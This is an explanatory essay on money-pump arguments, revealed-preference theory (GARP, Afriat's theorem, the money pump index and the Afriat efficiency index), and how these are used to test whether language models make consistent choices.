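# Money pumps as a measure of incoherent preferences in large language models, and the assumption of a stable utility

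## Utility, revealed preference and the choices of a language model

A money pump is a series of trades that takes money from someone whose choices are inconsistent. Philosophers and economists have long used the idea to argue that preferences ought to be consistent, and economists later turned it into a measure of how inconsistent a shopper's purchases are. The measure is now relevant to language models because people let them buy things, negotiate and choose investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that if a model's choices form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, the other party to a deal can take money from the person the model acts for.

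Suppose a model is buying a laptop for someone. Between laptops A and B it picks A, between B and C it picks B, and between C and A it picks C. It now holds A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the model, which picks C over A, accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and after that A for B and a dollar. The model ends with the laptop it started with and three dollars less, and the trader can go round again. (The story assumes that the model will pay a little for each swap and does not look ahead.)

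In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) report a circle of this kind in gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. They gave the model moral dilemmas in which it had to choose which of two people a runaway car would kill. Over many repetitions, it tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. This is the same pattern as in the laptop example, though it involves no money or trades.

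Chawla and colleagues use "preference" to mean only that a model's behaviour can look *as if* an ordering had produced it, and they make no claim about the model's internal mechanism. Economists don't need the word to mean more than that either. A preference in this sense is a pattern in recorded choices, and it implies nothing about whether a model wants or feels anything.

### Rankings and utility functions

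A preference relation compares options two at a time and ranks one at least as high as the other. Economists usually require it to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that every pair is ranked, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The laptop buyer answered every question, so its choices are complete, but they are not transitive.

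A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. No such numbers exist for the laptops, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which would make A's number higher than itself.

If there is no cycle and the number of options is finite, suitable numbers always exist. Suppose we start from any option, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that one, and so on. We must eventually reach an option that nothing beats, because there are finitely many options and returning to an earlier one would complete a cycle. We can give the unbeaten option the highest number, set it aside and repeat with the rest. The numbers represent only the order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as scores of 100, 7 and 0. When ties are allowed, only a loop with at least one strict preference rules out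 a utility function.

### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

A choice between two laptops without prices gives no information about money, so economists mostly work with purchases. Each observation records the prices of all the goods and the bundle the shopper bought at those prices. A bundle x lists the quantity of each good, and its cost at prices p, written p·x, is the sum of each price times the matching quantity.

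If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, economists call x *directly revealed preferred* to y. The preference is strict if y would have cost less, because the shopper could have bought y and spent the difference on more of some good. If x is directly revealed preferred to y in one purchase and y to z in another, x is *indirectly* revealed preferred to z, even if the shopper was never observed choosing x when z was affordable.

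Echenique, Lee and Shum define two consistency conditions in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), if x is directly revealed preferred to y, then y must not be strictly and directly revealed preferred to x. The generalized axiom (GARP) extends this to chains of any length, so a chain of direct revealed preferences must not lead back to its start if any preference in it is strict.

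It takes three purchases to see how the two conditions differ. Imagine a shopper who buys one bag of coffee on each trip and chooses among three brands:

| Trip | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Brand bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | C |

The shopper bought A when B was cheaper, B when C was cheaper, and C when A was cheaper. No two trips reveal opposite preferences, because when the shopper bought B, for instance, A cost more than B. The choices satisfy WARP but violate GARP, because together they form the same cycle as in the laptop example, this time with prices.

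Two purchases are enough for a violation when they directly reverse a preference. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods. At prices (1, 2), the consumer buys the bundle (1, 2), one unit of the first good and two of the second, for 5, when the bundle (2, 1) would have cost 4. At prices (2, 1), the consumer buys (2, 1) for 5, when (1, 2) would have cost 4. If more is always better, the first purchase requires U(1, 2) to be greater than U(2, 1) and the second requires the opposite, so no utility function U can satisfy both.

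This consumer buys more of whichever good is more expensive. The conflict disappears if the consumer instead buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase then costs 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5, so neither purchase reveals a preference over the other bundle.

A utility function *rationalises* a dataset if each bundle bought has the highest utility of any that was affordable. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises a finite set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) give the theorem in full in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. "Strictly increasing" means that more of any good is better. Without some such condition, a function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalise any purchases.

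One half of the theorem is short. If a chain led from x back to x with a strict step in it, utility would never rise along the chain and would fall at least once, so U(x) would have to be greater than U(x). The other half builds the function. GARP guarantees that each observation t can have a number uᵗ and a positive weight λᵗ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

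The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all the observations. For the exchanged bundles above, setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 works. Apart from a constant, the utility of a units of the first good and b units of the second is then the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. At prices (1, 2), the bundle costs a + 2b, so a budget of 4 allows a utility of at most 4, which the bundle (2, 1) reaches.

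Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, treats the "if and only if" as a reason to apply the theorem to language models. If a model's answers satisfy GARP, no further test of the same answers can show that it fails to maximise a utility function. However, many utility functions fit the same finite data, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model can still pursue terrible ends.

Afriat's theorem treats quantities as divisible, and Dziewulski and colleagues note that a utility maximiser can violate GARP when every good comes only in whole units. This does not happen if the shopper can spend what is left on at least one divisible good. So the coffee purchases show a real inconsistency only if the unit of money saved by taking the cheaper bag was worth having. The same condition applies to a model choosing between whole laptops, and the prompt may not tell the model what happens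 to the leftover money.

### One function for every observation

Afriat's theorem concerns whether a single utility function, unchanged over time, fits all the observed purchases. Anyone who reads a GARP violation as a failure to maximise utility therefore assumes stable utility, meaning that the same function underlies every observation.

A single purchase can never violate GARP, because no bundle costs less than itself. A violation takes at least two purchases, and it always has at least two explanations. Either the shopper failed to choose the best bundle, or the shopper's standard for what was best changed between purchases. Suppose the goods in the example from Lanier and colleagues are ice cream and soup, respectively, and the shopper made the first purchase in January and the second in July. A change in taste with the seasons would explain the violation without any confusion on the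 shopper's part. Prices and quantities alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Some economists have dropped the assumption of a stable utility and measured how much variation in tastes the data require. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues look for the smallest change in tastes that would rationalise the observed choices, and use it to examine how much prices and tastes each contributed to changes in tobacco consumption. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) uses blocks of observations that each satisfy GARP, so that by Afriat's theorem each block has its own utility function. An account with varying tastes can always be made to fit, since each purchase can be its own block. It explains the choices only when a few blocks, or a small change in tastes, are enough.

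The usual defence of assuming that a household has a stable utility is that the same people do the shopping. It is less obvious what stays the same in a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a translation question, because the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing across explicit budgets, while tests of language models treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within the batch, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. This is sensible, but it means that the chooser's stability is partly a result of how the experimenter sets up the test.

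### How a language model makes a choice

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. Suppose the label "A" has a logit of 2, "B" has a logit of 1, and everything else is negligible. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure is 88%, at temperature 2 it is 62%, and as the temperature approaches zero the answer is always A. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule has exactly the form of a random utility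 model, in which each choice maximises a utility that contains a random part.

The model's weights do not change between questions, so the same prompt yields essentially the same logits. In that respect a language model is more stable than a household. But each new menu is a new prompt and produces new logits. Buchanan and Foster observe that the ordering within one prompt is transitive by construction, because every option has a number and numbers cannot form a cycle. Cycles can arise only between prompts, when A scores above B in one menu, B above C in another and C above A in a third. A transitivity test on a language model therefore tests whether separate menus share one ordering, as the stable-utility assumption requires.

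Researchers collect the choices in several ways, and the format determines which tests they can run. The most common format is a forced choice between labelled options. Buchanan and Foster describe two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, tell the model to reply with only A or B, and end the prompt with "I choose Option". The next token is therefore the choice, and the model has no room to reason before it answers. They ask each question in a separate session. The twelve models they tested were available in June 2026 and include GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, but none of the twelve is a current flagship.

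Even a forced-choice prompt can fail to reveal a preference. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels on offer, and Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in hard moral cases, or state that they are picking at random. Their own design covers all 1,225 pairs from a set of 50 items, with four wordings, both orders of presentation and randomly assigned labels. It can detect cycles but cannot put a monetary value on them, because it includes no prices.

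In a budget allocation task, the experimenter gives the model an income and a price for each good and asks it to divide the money. The prices and the bundle the model chooses are the data that Afriat's theorem needs. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such tasks in 2023, covering decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others.

A third format measures willingness to pay, the highest price a buyer would accept. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes this as the price at which buying and not buying are equally good. Researchers can estimate it from many choices at different prices, or ask the model for a figure. Asking is quick, but stated prices, like logits, give each item a single number, so they cannot form a cycle however erratic the model is. Inconsistency shows up only if the experimenter asks again or checks the stated prices against what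 the model buys.

Researchers must also decide how to record a model's choices. With open-weight models, they can read the logits directly from one pass through the model. With closed models, they usually have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model answers A sixty times in a hundred, they could record sixty choices of A and forty of B, or a single choice of A by majority. Only the first record contains a reversal, although both describe the same behavior.

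## What a money pump shows and what it assumes

The buyer in the laptop example loses three dollars. Inferring from this loss that something is wrong with its preferences takes two steps, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. The first is that cyclic preferences expose the buyer to exploitation, and the second is that exposure to exploitation shows the buyer is irrational. Philosophers have disputed both steps.

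### From Ramsey to Gustafsson

Frank Ramsey made an argument of this kind about beliefs, in an essay published in 1931. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, and bets accordingly. They pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) counts Dutch books as money pumps aimed at beliefs.

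The best-known story about preferences comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. A certain Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because one step in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. The department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move up to full, and can then offer to return him to the assistant professorship for a further payment.

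Their main argument was that a rational chooser picks an option to which it prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. The bribes were secondary, and Gustafsson doubts that the authors even meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept for free. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

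Gustafsson's book uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. He admits that he has only something close to a money pump for one axiom, continuity.

### The premises

In its simplest form, the argument about the laptops assumes the following:

1. The buyer strictly prefers each laptop on offer to the one it holds.
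2. It will pay some fee for the swap.
3. It acts on each preference as the offer comes, without thinking about later offers.
4. Its preferences stay the same throughout.
5. It ends with the laptop it started with, minus the fees.

Gustafsson argues that the loss shows irrationality because it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. He also holds that preferences are irrational if they would force their owner to do this in at least one possible situation.

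The word "strictly" matters because someone who is indifferent between two laptops has no reason to pay for a swap. Mongin notes that the classic argument therefore covers only cycles in which every preference is strict. Gustafsson's example of a different kind of intransitivity is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. This is a loop with a single strict preference in it, the same kind of loop that GARP forbids. Gustafsson turns it into a strict cycle with lotteries. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and that each lottery pays out in coffee:

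| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Y | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Z | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

The drinker cares about the difference between X and Y only in event 3, where X is better. Similarly, the difference between Y and Z matters only in event 2, where Y is better, and the difference between Z and X matters only in event 1, where Z is better. A drinker who prefers a lottery that is never worse and sometimes better therefore strictly prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and will pay to trade around this cycle.

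The fee must be something the chooser cares about, though it need not be money. Gustafsson assumes only that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up some small amount to get the preferred thing. If that amount is smaller than the smallest coin, the trader can charge a coin with some low probability instead. Gustafsson's assumption is hard to deny for people. It is an extra assumption for a language model that has only answered A or B, because those answers don't show that the model would have given up a dollar.

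### A buyer who looks ahead

A trader with better information can take money from anybody, so a convincing pump has to work on a buyer who knows every offer in advance. The standard pump fails against such a buyer, who can reason backwards from the last offer (backward induction). Suppose, for simplicity, that the trader charges only for the last swap. At that offer, the buyer would trade B and a dollar for A. Accepting B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A and one dollar less, and the buyer would rather keep C. So it takes C at the first offer, refuses the next swap, and has a laptop it prefers to its original one without having paid anything.

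Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump in 2020 that gets round this. The buyer again starts with A, and it knows that the trader will make up to three offers and will leave as soon as it accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay a dollar.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

A buyer who refused all three offers would keep A without paying. But if this buyer reached the third offer, it would take C, which it prefers to A. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first it is choosing between A minus a dollar and B. It prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so it pays the dollar. It pays because it looks ahead, which is also how it avoided the standard pump.

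Some earlier pumps against buyers with foresight assumed that the buyer would keep trusting its own rationality even after making a mistake, which is a doubtful assumption. In this pump, the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the trading, so the argument needs to assume only that the buyer chooses rationally, and expects to, as long as it has made no mistake. If the cycle would persist under small changes in the price of every option, Gustafsson can also lengthen the series of offers until the buyer pays more than a million dollars at the start.

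It also matters that the buyer ends up with A. Gustafsson denies that a pump proves irrationality if someone who starts with A may finish with B or C minus a fee. The buyer may prefer the result to what it had, and the trader has given up a laptop.

A related objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers can exploit even a perfectly consistent person. A trader could keep offering a little more money, on condition that anyone who accepts every offer must return it all and pay a penalty. To avoid the penalty, a consistent person has to stop accepting at some point, and so passes up money they could have had. Gustafsson replies that passing up a gain is not the same as paying for what one already has. A consistent person who looks ahead will not accept every offer, and so need not pay the penalty.

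### Sticking to a plan, and noticing the trick

A buyer who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and kept to it, would leave with A and all its money. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. Gustafsson identifies six accounts of how it might work and rejects all six as answers to the money-pump argument.

On the most direct account, the buyer follows its plan even when it would now prefer C. Gustafsson answers that the buyer's preferences already include everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. Or the buyer might change its preferences when it makes the plan, so that it no longer prefers C. It then escapes by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show it should do. If the plan instead makes the buyer unable to accept later offers, the buyer has an option that the original problem didn't include, and a trader could make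 that option too costly to use.

The remaining accounts change what the buyer cares about, or how firmly the plan binds it. A buyer might have a second-order preference for being steadfast, but Gustafsson thinks anything of that kind belongs among its ordinary preferences. It might then treat "C, having broken my plan" as a worse outcome than plain C. (The sixth account, on which the buyer keeps to a plan unless it prefers to abandon it, doesn't help with a strict cycle, but it matters for options that the chooser can't rank.)

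Ordinary people would probably refuse for the simpler reason that they had noticed what the trader was doing. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the formal argument works only for choosers with no memory, and that this is very restrictive. Gustafsson would answer that the buyer may remember everything, but that the past should make no difference. By the third offer of the standard pump, the buyer can no longer keep A for free. It can have either B or A minus a dollar, and it prefers A minus a dollar.

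The buyer could reply that "A, bought back when I could have kept it" is not the same thing as A. Gustafsson points out that if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, no series of choices is inconsistent, because every apparent cycle disappears under some description. That is a good reason to limit how finely we describe them. He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about being pumped. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Someone who turns down the third offer because they resent the trader doesn't seem obviously confused, and the case against them depends on a view about what is worth caring about.

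Whether a language model can notice a money pump depends on how the experiment is set up. When experimenters ask each question in a separate session, as Buchanan and Foster do, the model cannot see its earlier trades. In a single conversation, the prompt includes them.

### Preferences that change between offers

Gustafsson stipulates that the buyer's preferences stay the same. Several philosophers and economists have objected that people must be allowed to change their minds. Gustafsson agrees that changing one's mind isn't irrational, but says it doesn't vindicate the original preferences, because if the buyer has to abandon the cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, the argument has succeeded.

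This works against someone who defends a cycle, but it is less help to an observer who has only a list of choices and wants to know whether there is a cycle. Davidson and colleagues saw this difficulty in 1955. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, and each may come from a momentary ranking that is rational. They wrote that if a preference is only a single choice, we can never establish how anyone ranks more than two options. They preferred to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with choices as evidence for them. If they learned that Mr. S. had changed his mind between choices, they would reconsider their verdict on him. The idea that preferences last over a period is an early form of the stable-utility assumption. A philosopher can stipulate it in an example, but an experimenter has to find evidence for it.

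A trader can also make money from a person whose tastes change, even if that person is rational. A shopper who prefers soup in winter and ice cream in summer may pay a small fee twice a year to swap one for the other, and gets what they want each time.

A change in preference is harder to excuse when the chooser can foresee it and would pay to prevent it. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, build a pump on such changes. The pump targets someone who would rather bet on an urn with half red balls than on either colour from an urn with an unknown mix. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a person will face a case like this. The person now prefers bet X to bet Y, but knows that they will no longer prefer X once they learn whether some proposition is true, whatever the answer. Suppose they hold X minus a penny.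 They can pay another penny to stop there, or learn the answer and then choose between Y and what they hold. They foresee that they would switch to Y, which they now like less than X minus two pennies, so they pay and end up with X minus two pennies. If they had refused every offer, they would have kept X minus one penny.

The person's preferences between bets change in this example, but their preferences over final outcomes stay the same. Elga and Gustafsson grant that a full argument would still have to answer the many objections to inferring that someone is irrational because they can be exploited.

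### Options the chooser cannot rank

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles may still be unable to rank some pairs of options. Thornley (2023), *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither may be indifferent, or may be unable to rank them, which philosophers call a *preferential gap*. Improving one option slightly can distinguish indifference from a gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone with a gap between the egg and the album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), *Small amendment arguments*, identify the rationality conditions that this type of argument needs to reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the argument need not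 show any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A forced-choice test can't show that a language model's preferences are complete, because the model has to pick an option even when it has no preference and isn't indifferent.

The obvious pump for a gap has the owner of the egg swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but nothing compels the owner to make both, and the trader may simply end up with an egg in place of an album. Gustafsson therefore constructs a stronger pump. The owner starts with the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, leaving once the owner accepts one:

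1. Keep the egg and pay a dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar.

He assumes a rule of precaution, which is to avoid any path that might end worse and can't end better. At the fourth offer the owner might accept or refuse. Refusing the third could therefore lead to the album minus a dollar, and could never lead to anything the owner prefers to the album, so the rule requires taking the album. At the second offer the choice is between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and the owner might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost two dollars and could not lead to anything preferable, so the rule requires paying one dollar.

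Thornley thinks the owner can avoid all of this by never choosing anything they like less than something they have already turned down. An owner who has refused the album will not later take the album minus a dollar, and so can safely keep the egg. Thornley argues that if the owner's strict preferences are transitive and the owner can look ahead, this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never requires the owner to act against a preference.

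Gustafsson considers a close relative of this policy, the sixth account of resolute choice, and accepts that it would block his argument if rationality required it. He denies that rationality requires it, because taking the album minus a dollar at the last offer is not irrational. But Thornley is concerned with what advanced AI systems will do. Writers on AI safety had predicted that such systems would behave as expected-utility maximisers, arguing that certain theorems show any other behaviour to be exploitable. To answer that prediction, Thornley needs to show only that a system could follow the policy and would have good reason to.

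The title of Thornley's essay refers to those theorems. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that a chooser maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. That theorem does not involve exploitation. Another, the complete class theorem, concerns strategies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps connect the axioms with exploitation, but they need substantive assumptions, so their conclusions are not theorems.

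Some critics replied that these are theorems about coherence, but that dispute is mostly about the word. A more serious reply is that a chooser who remembers what it has refused, and acts on it, looks from the outside just like one with complete preferences. That may be true within one series of trades, but the owner can choose differently in a new series. Suppose the owner has the egg on Monday and refuses to trade it for the album plus a dollar, then starts Tuesday with the album and refuses to trade it for the egg plus a dollar. No trader has gained anything, but an observer who pools the two days will record a cycle. Pooling a language model's answers from separate sessions carries the same risk of mistaking a gap in its preferences for a cycle.

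None of this helps the laptop buyer. If it followed Thornley's policy in the standard pump, it would have to refuse A minus a dollar at the last offer, even though it prefers that to B. This is why Thornley assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity in general depend on completeness, but his arguments against strict cycles, and against loops with at least one strict preference, do not. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, also judges the pump for transitivity more serious than the one for completeness.

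### Irrationality, exploitation and measurement

People who use money pump arguments may be claiming that cyclic preferences are irrational, that choosers who have them will lose money, or that the amount a trader could extract from these choosers measures how inconsistent their preferences are. These claims need different evidence.

Gustafsson argues only that cyclic preferences are irrational. For his argument, the pump must be possible but need not be likely, because he thinks that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. He isn't predicting that people with cyclic preferences will be exploited, as his exchange with Arif Ahmed shows. Ahmed proposed a rule of choice under which someone with cyclic preferences would refuse to pay in the pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed. He said that people who follow this rule avoid exploitation, even if the rule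 is irrational. Gustafsson replied that this is irrelevant to whether the preferences are irrational, which can be true even if Ahmed is right.

Cyclic choosers lose money only if they meet a trader who knows their preferences, can make the offers, and keeps the profit. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in a 2007 paper, *Safety in Markets*, that competition protects consumers even when their preferences are unusual. If one trader charges a dollar for a swap, a rival can charge fifty cents, and so on until the swap is nearly free. A monopolist has no rivals to undercut it. Buchanan and Foster's warning about models that make deals for people is also a claim about exploitation, so a cycle in a model's answers supports it only in part. Exploitation also requires a counterpart who can find the cycle and has no rivals.

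Echenique and colleagues use the pump purely for measurement. They call their arbitrageur, the trader who profits from the inconsistency, "a fictional character", and they take no position on whether real ones drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market. Their calculation uses only purchases the shopper has already made. In the example from Lanier and colleagues, the consumer paid 5 for each of two bundles that would have cost 4 at the prices of the other occasion. An imaginary trader who bought each bundle at 4 and sold it to the consumer at 5 would make 2 in all. This sum doesn't depend on whether such a trader exists or whether the consumer would have seen through one. Foresight and resolute choice can defeat an actual pump, but they don't change the measure as long as the recorded purchases stay the same.

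The philosophical argument doesn't support the idea that a larger sum means a worse inconsistency. Gustafsson, following Frederic Schick, holds that any payment is enough, because the sign of irrationality is being exploited, whatever the amount. In the laptop story, the amount depends mostly on how many times the trader repeats the cycle. Echenique and colleagues avoid that problem by counting a single pass through the recorded purchases and comparing the profit with what the shopper spent. But they still assume that the shopper's utility is stable. If it isn't, the same sum may measure a change of taste.

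## The money pump index: the cost of a cycle of choices

In the example from Lanier and colleagues, an imaginary trader makes 2 from a consumer who spent 10 in all, or 20% of the spending. That percentage is the money pump index (MPI) of the cycle. Echenique and colleagues define it for any chain of purchases that violates GARP. If the chain runs through observations 1, 2, ..., n and back to 1, then

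MPI = Σₖ pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σₖ pᵏ·xᵏ,

where k runs from 1 to n and xⁿ⁺¹ stands for x¹.

The denominator is the shopper's total spending on the purchases in the chain. In the numerator, xᵏ⁺¹ is the next bundle in the chain, which the shopper could have afforded at prices pᵏ. The difference pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) is the amount the shopper would have saved by buying it instead. Because the chain violates GARP, none of these differences is negative and at least one is positive. Their sum is the profit from one pass through the chain for a trader who buys each bundle at the prices of the observation before it. Dividing by total spending allows comparisons between households with different budgets.

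The MPI for the three coffee purchases is 50%. On each trip the shopper spent 2 on a bag when the next brand in the cycle cost 1, so someone exploiting the cycle could make a profit of 3 on the shopper's total spending of 6.

A shopper who violates GARP usually has several cycles, each with its own MPI. Echenique and colleagues summarise these MPIs by their mean or median.

### Three purchases worked through

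Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three goods and three purchases. The last three columns show what each bundle would have cost on each trip:

| Trip | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 2) | 11 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | (2, 4, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | 12 | 13 | 15 |

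The shopper spent 11, 9 and 15. Three cycles violate GARP:

- Trips 1 and 2: bundle 2 would have saved 3 on trip 1, and bundle 1 would have saved 2 on trip 2. The MPI is 5/20, or 0.250.
- Trips 2 and 3: bundle 3 would have saved 1 on trip 2, and bundle 2 would have saved 2 on trip 3. The MPI is 3/24, or 0.125.
- Trips 1, 2 and 3, in that order: the savings are 3, 1 and 3. The MPI is 7/35, or 0.200.

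Trips 1 and 3 do not form a cycle on their own, because bundle 3 is bundle 1 plus another unit of the third good. It costs more than bundle 1 at any prices, so the shopper couldn't have afforded it on trip 1. This also rules out a cycle through all three trips in the opposite order.

The mean of the three indices is about 0.192 and the median is 0.200. The saving of 3 on trip 1 enters two of the three cycles, so the mean counts it twice. Kader mentions a 2026 working paper by Caradonna that avoids this double counting by using only the number of independent cycles.

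### The Afriat efficiency index

Most studies of this kind report a different number, the Afriat efficiency index (AEI), also known as the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI. Chen and colleagues used it to score GPT-3.5. To calculate it, we shrink every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and count x as revealed preferred to y only if y fits within the smaller budget. The AEI is the largest e that leaves no GARP violation. (Strictly, it is the limit of such values, since a violation may still be there at the limit itself.)

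In Kader's example, bundle 2 would have cost 8/11 of what the shopper spent on trip 1, and bundle 1 would have cost 7/9 of what they spent on trip 2. Once e falls below 7/9, bundle 1 no longer fits the budget for trip 2, and the cycle between these trips disappears. The other two cycles disappear sooner, when e falls below 8/9. The AEI is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

An AEI calculation breaks each cycle at the link with the smallest proportional saving, and the other links have no further effect. The MPI adds up the savings at every link. If bundle 2 had cost 6 rather than 8 on trip 1, the AEI would still be 7/9, but the MPI of the cycle between trips 1 and 2 would rise from 25% to 35%.

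Echenique and colleagues construct an example in which the two indices disagree almost completely. It depends on a small number δ. With δ = 0.1, the figures are roughly as follows:

| Trip | Prices | Bundle bought | Amount spent | Cost of the next bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0.1) | (0.01, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.1, 10) | (0.0099, 0.0099) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 |

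On trips 1 and 2, the next bundle costs exactly what the shopper spent, so any cut in the budgets removes every cycle. The AEI is therefore 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. But the MPI of the cycle is 0.99/1.2, or about 83%, and it approaches 100% as δ shrinks.

This looks like a serious failure of the AEI, but I would not be so quick to side with the MPI here.

The saving on trip 3 is large only because the shopper bought a hundred times as much of the first good on that trip as on trip 1. If the shopper had bought slightly less on trip 1 and slightly more on trip 3, the cycle would disappear and the MPI would drop from 83% to zero.

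Andrews notes that the MPI is positive exactly when GARP fails but can jump when the chosen bundles change slightly, while the AEI changes smoothly but can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Because jumps are a nuisance in training models, Andrews uses 1 − AEI as the training penalty. He also proves that an AEI of 1 almost certainly means that GARP holds under three conditions: the experimenter draws each set of prices independently from a continuous distribution, the chooser spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own question. Asking a language model each question in a separate session helps meet the last condition. Round prices such as 1, 2 and 3 violate the first and make exact ties likely.

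### What the numbers mean

Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that many studies are wrong to describe a consumer with an AEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of their income. In his example, a consumer spends 1 on bundle 1 and then 1 on bundle 2. Bundle 2 would have cost 0.5 on the first occasion, and bundle 1 would have cost 0.8 on the second, so the AEI is 0.8. If the consumer had swapped the two purchases, the same bundles would have cost 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35%, which is the MPI.

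Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the AEI with a more careful reading. If the AEI is 0.8, there is a well-behaved utility function for which the consumer never overspent by more than about 20% for the utility obtained. For any other such function, the consumer overspent by about 20% or more on at least one purchase. Echenique recommends this wording, which describes the worst purchase and so doesn't imply that the consumer wasted a fifth of their total income.

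Echenique also doubts that the AEI can rank people by how irrational they are. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who have the same two utility functions. Over ten periods, Alice uses one of them nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. Alice seems much more consistent, yet both have an AEI of 0.8.

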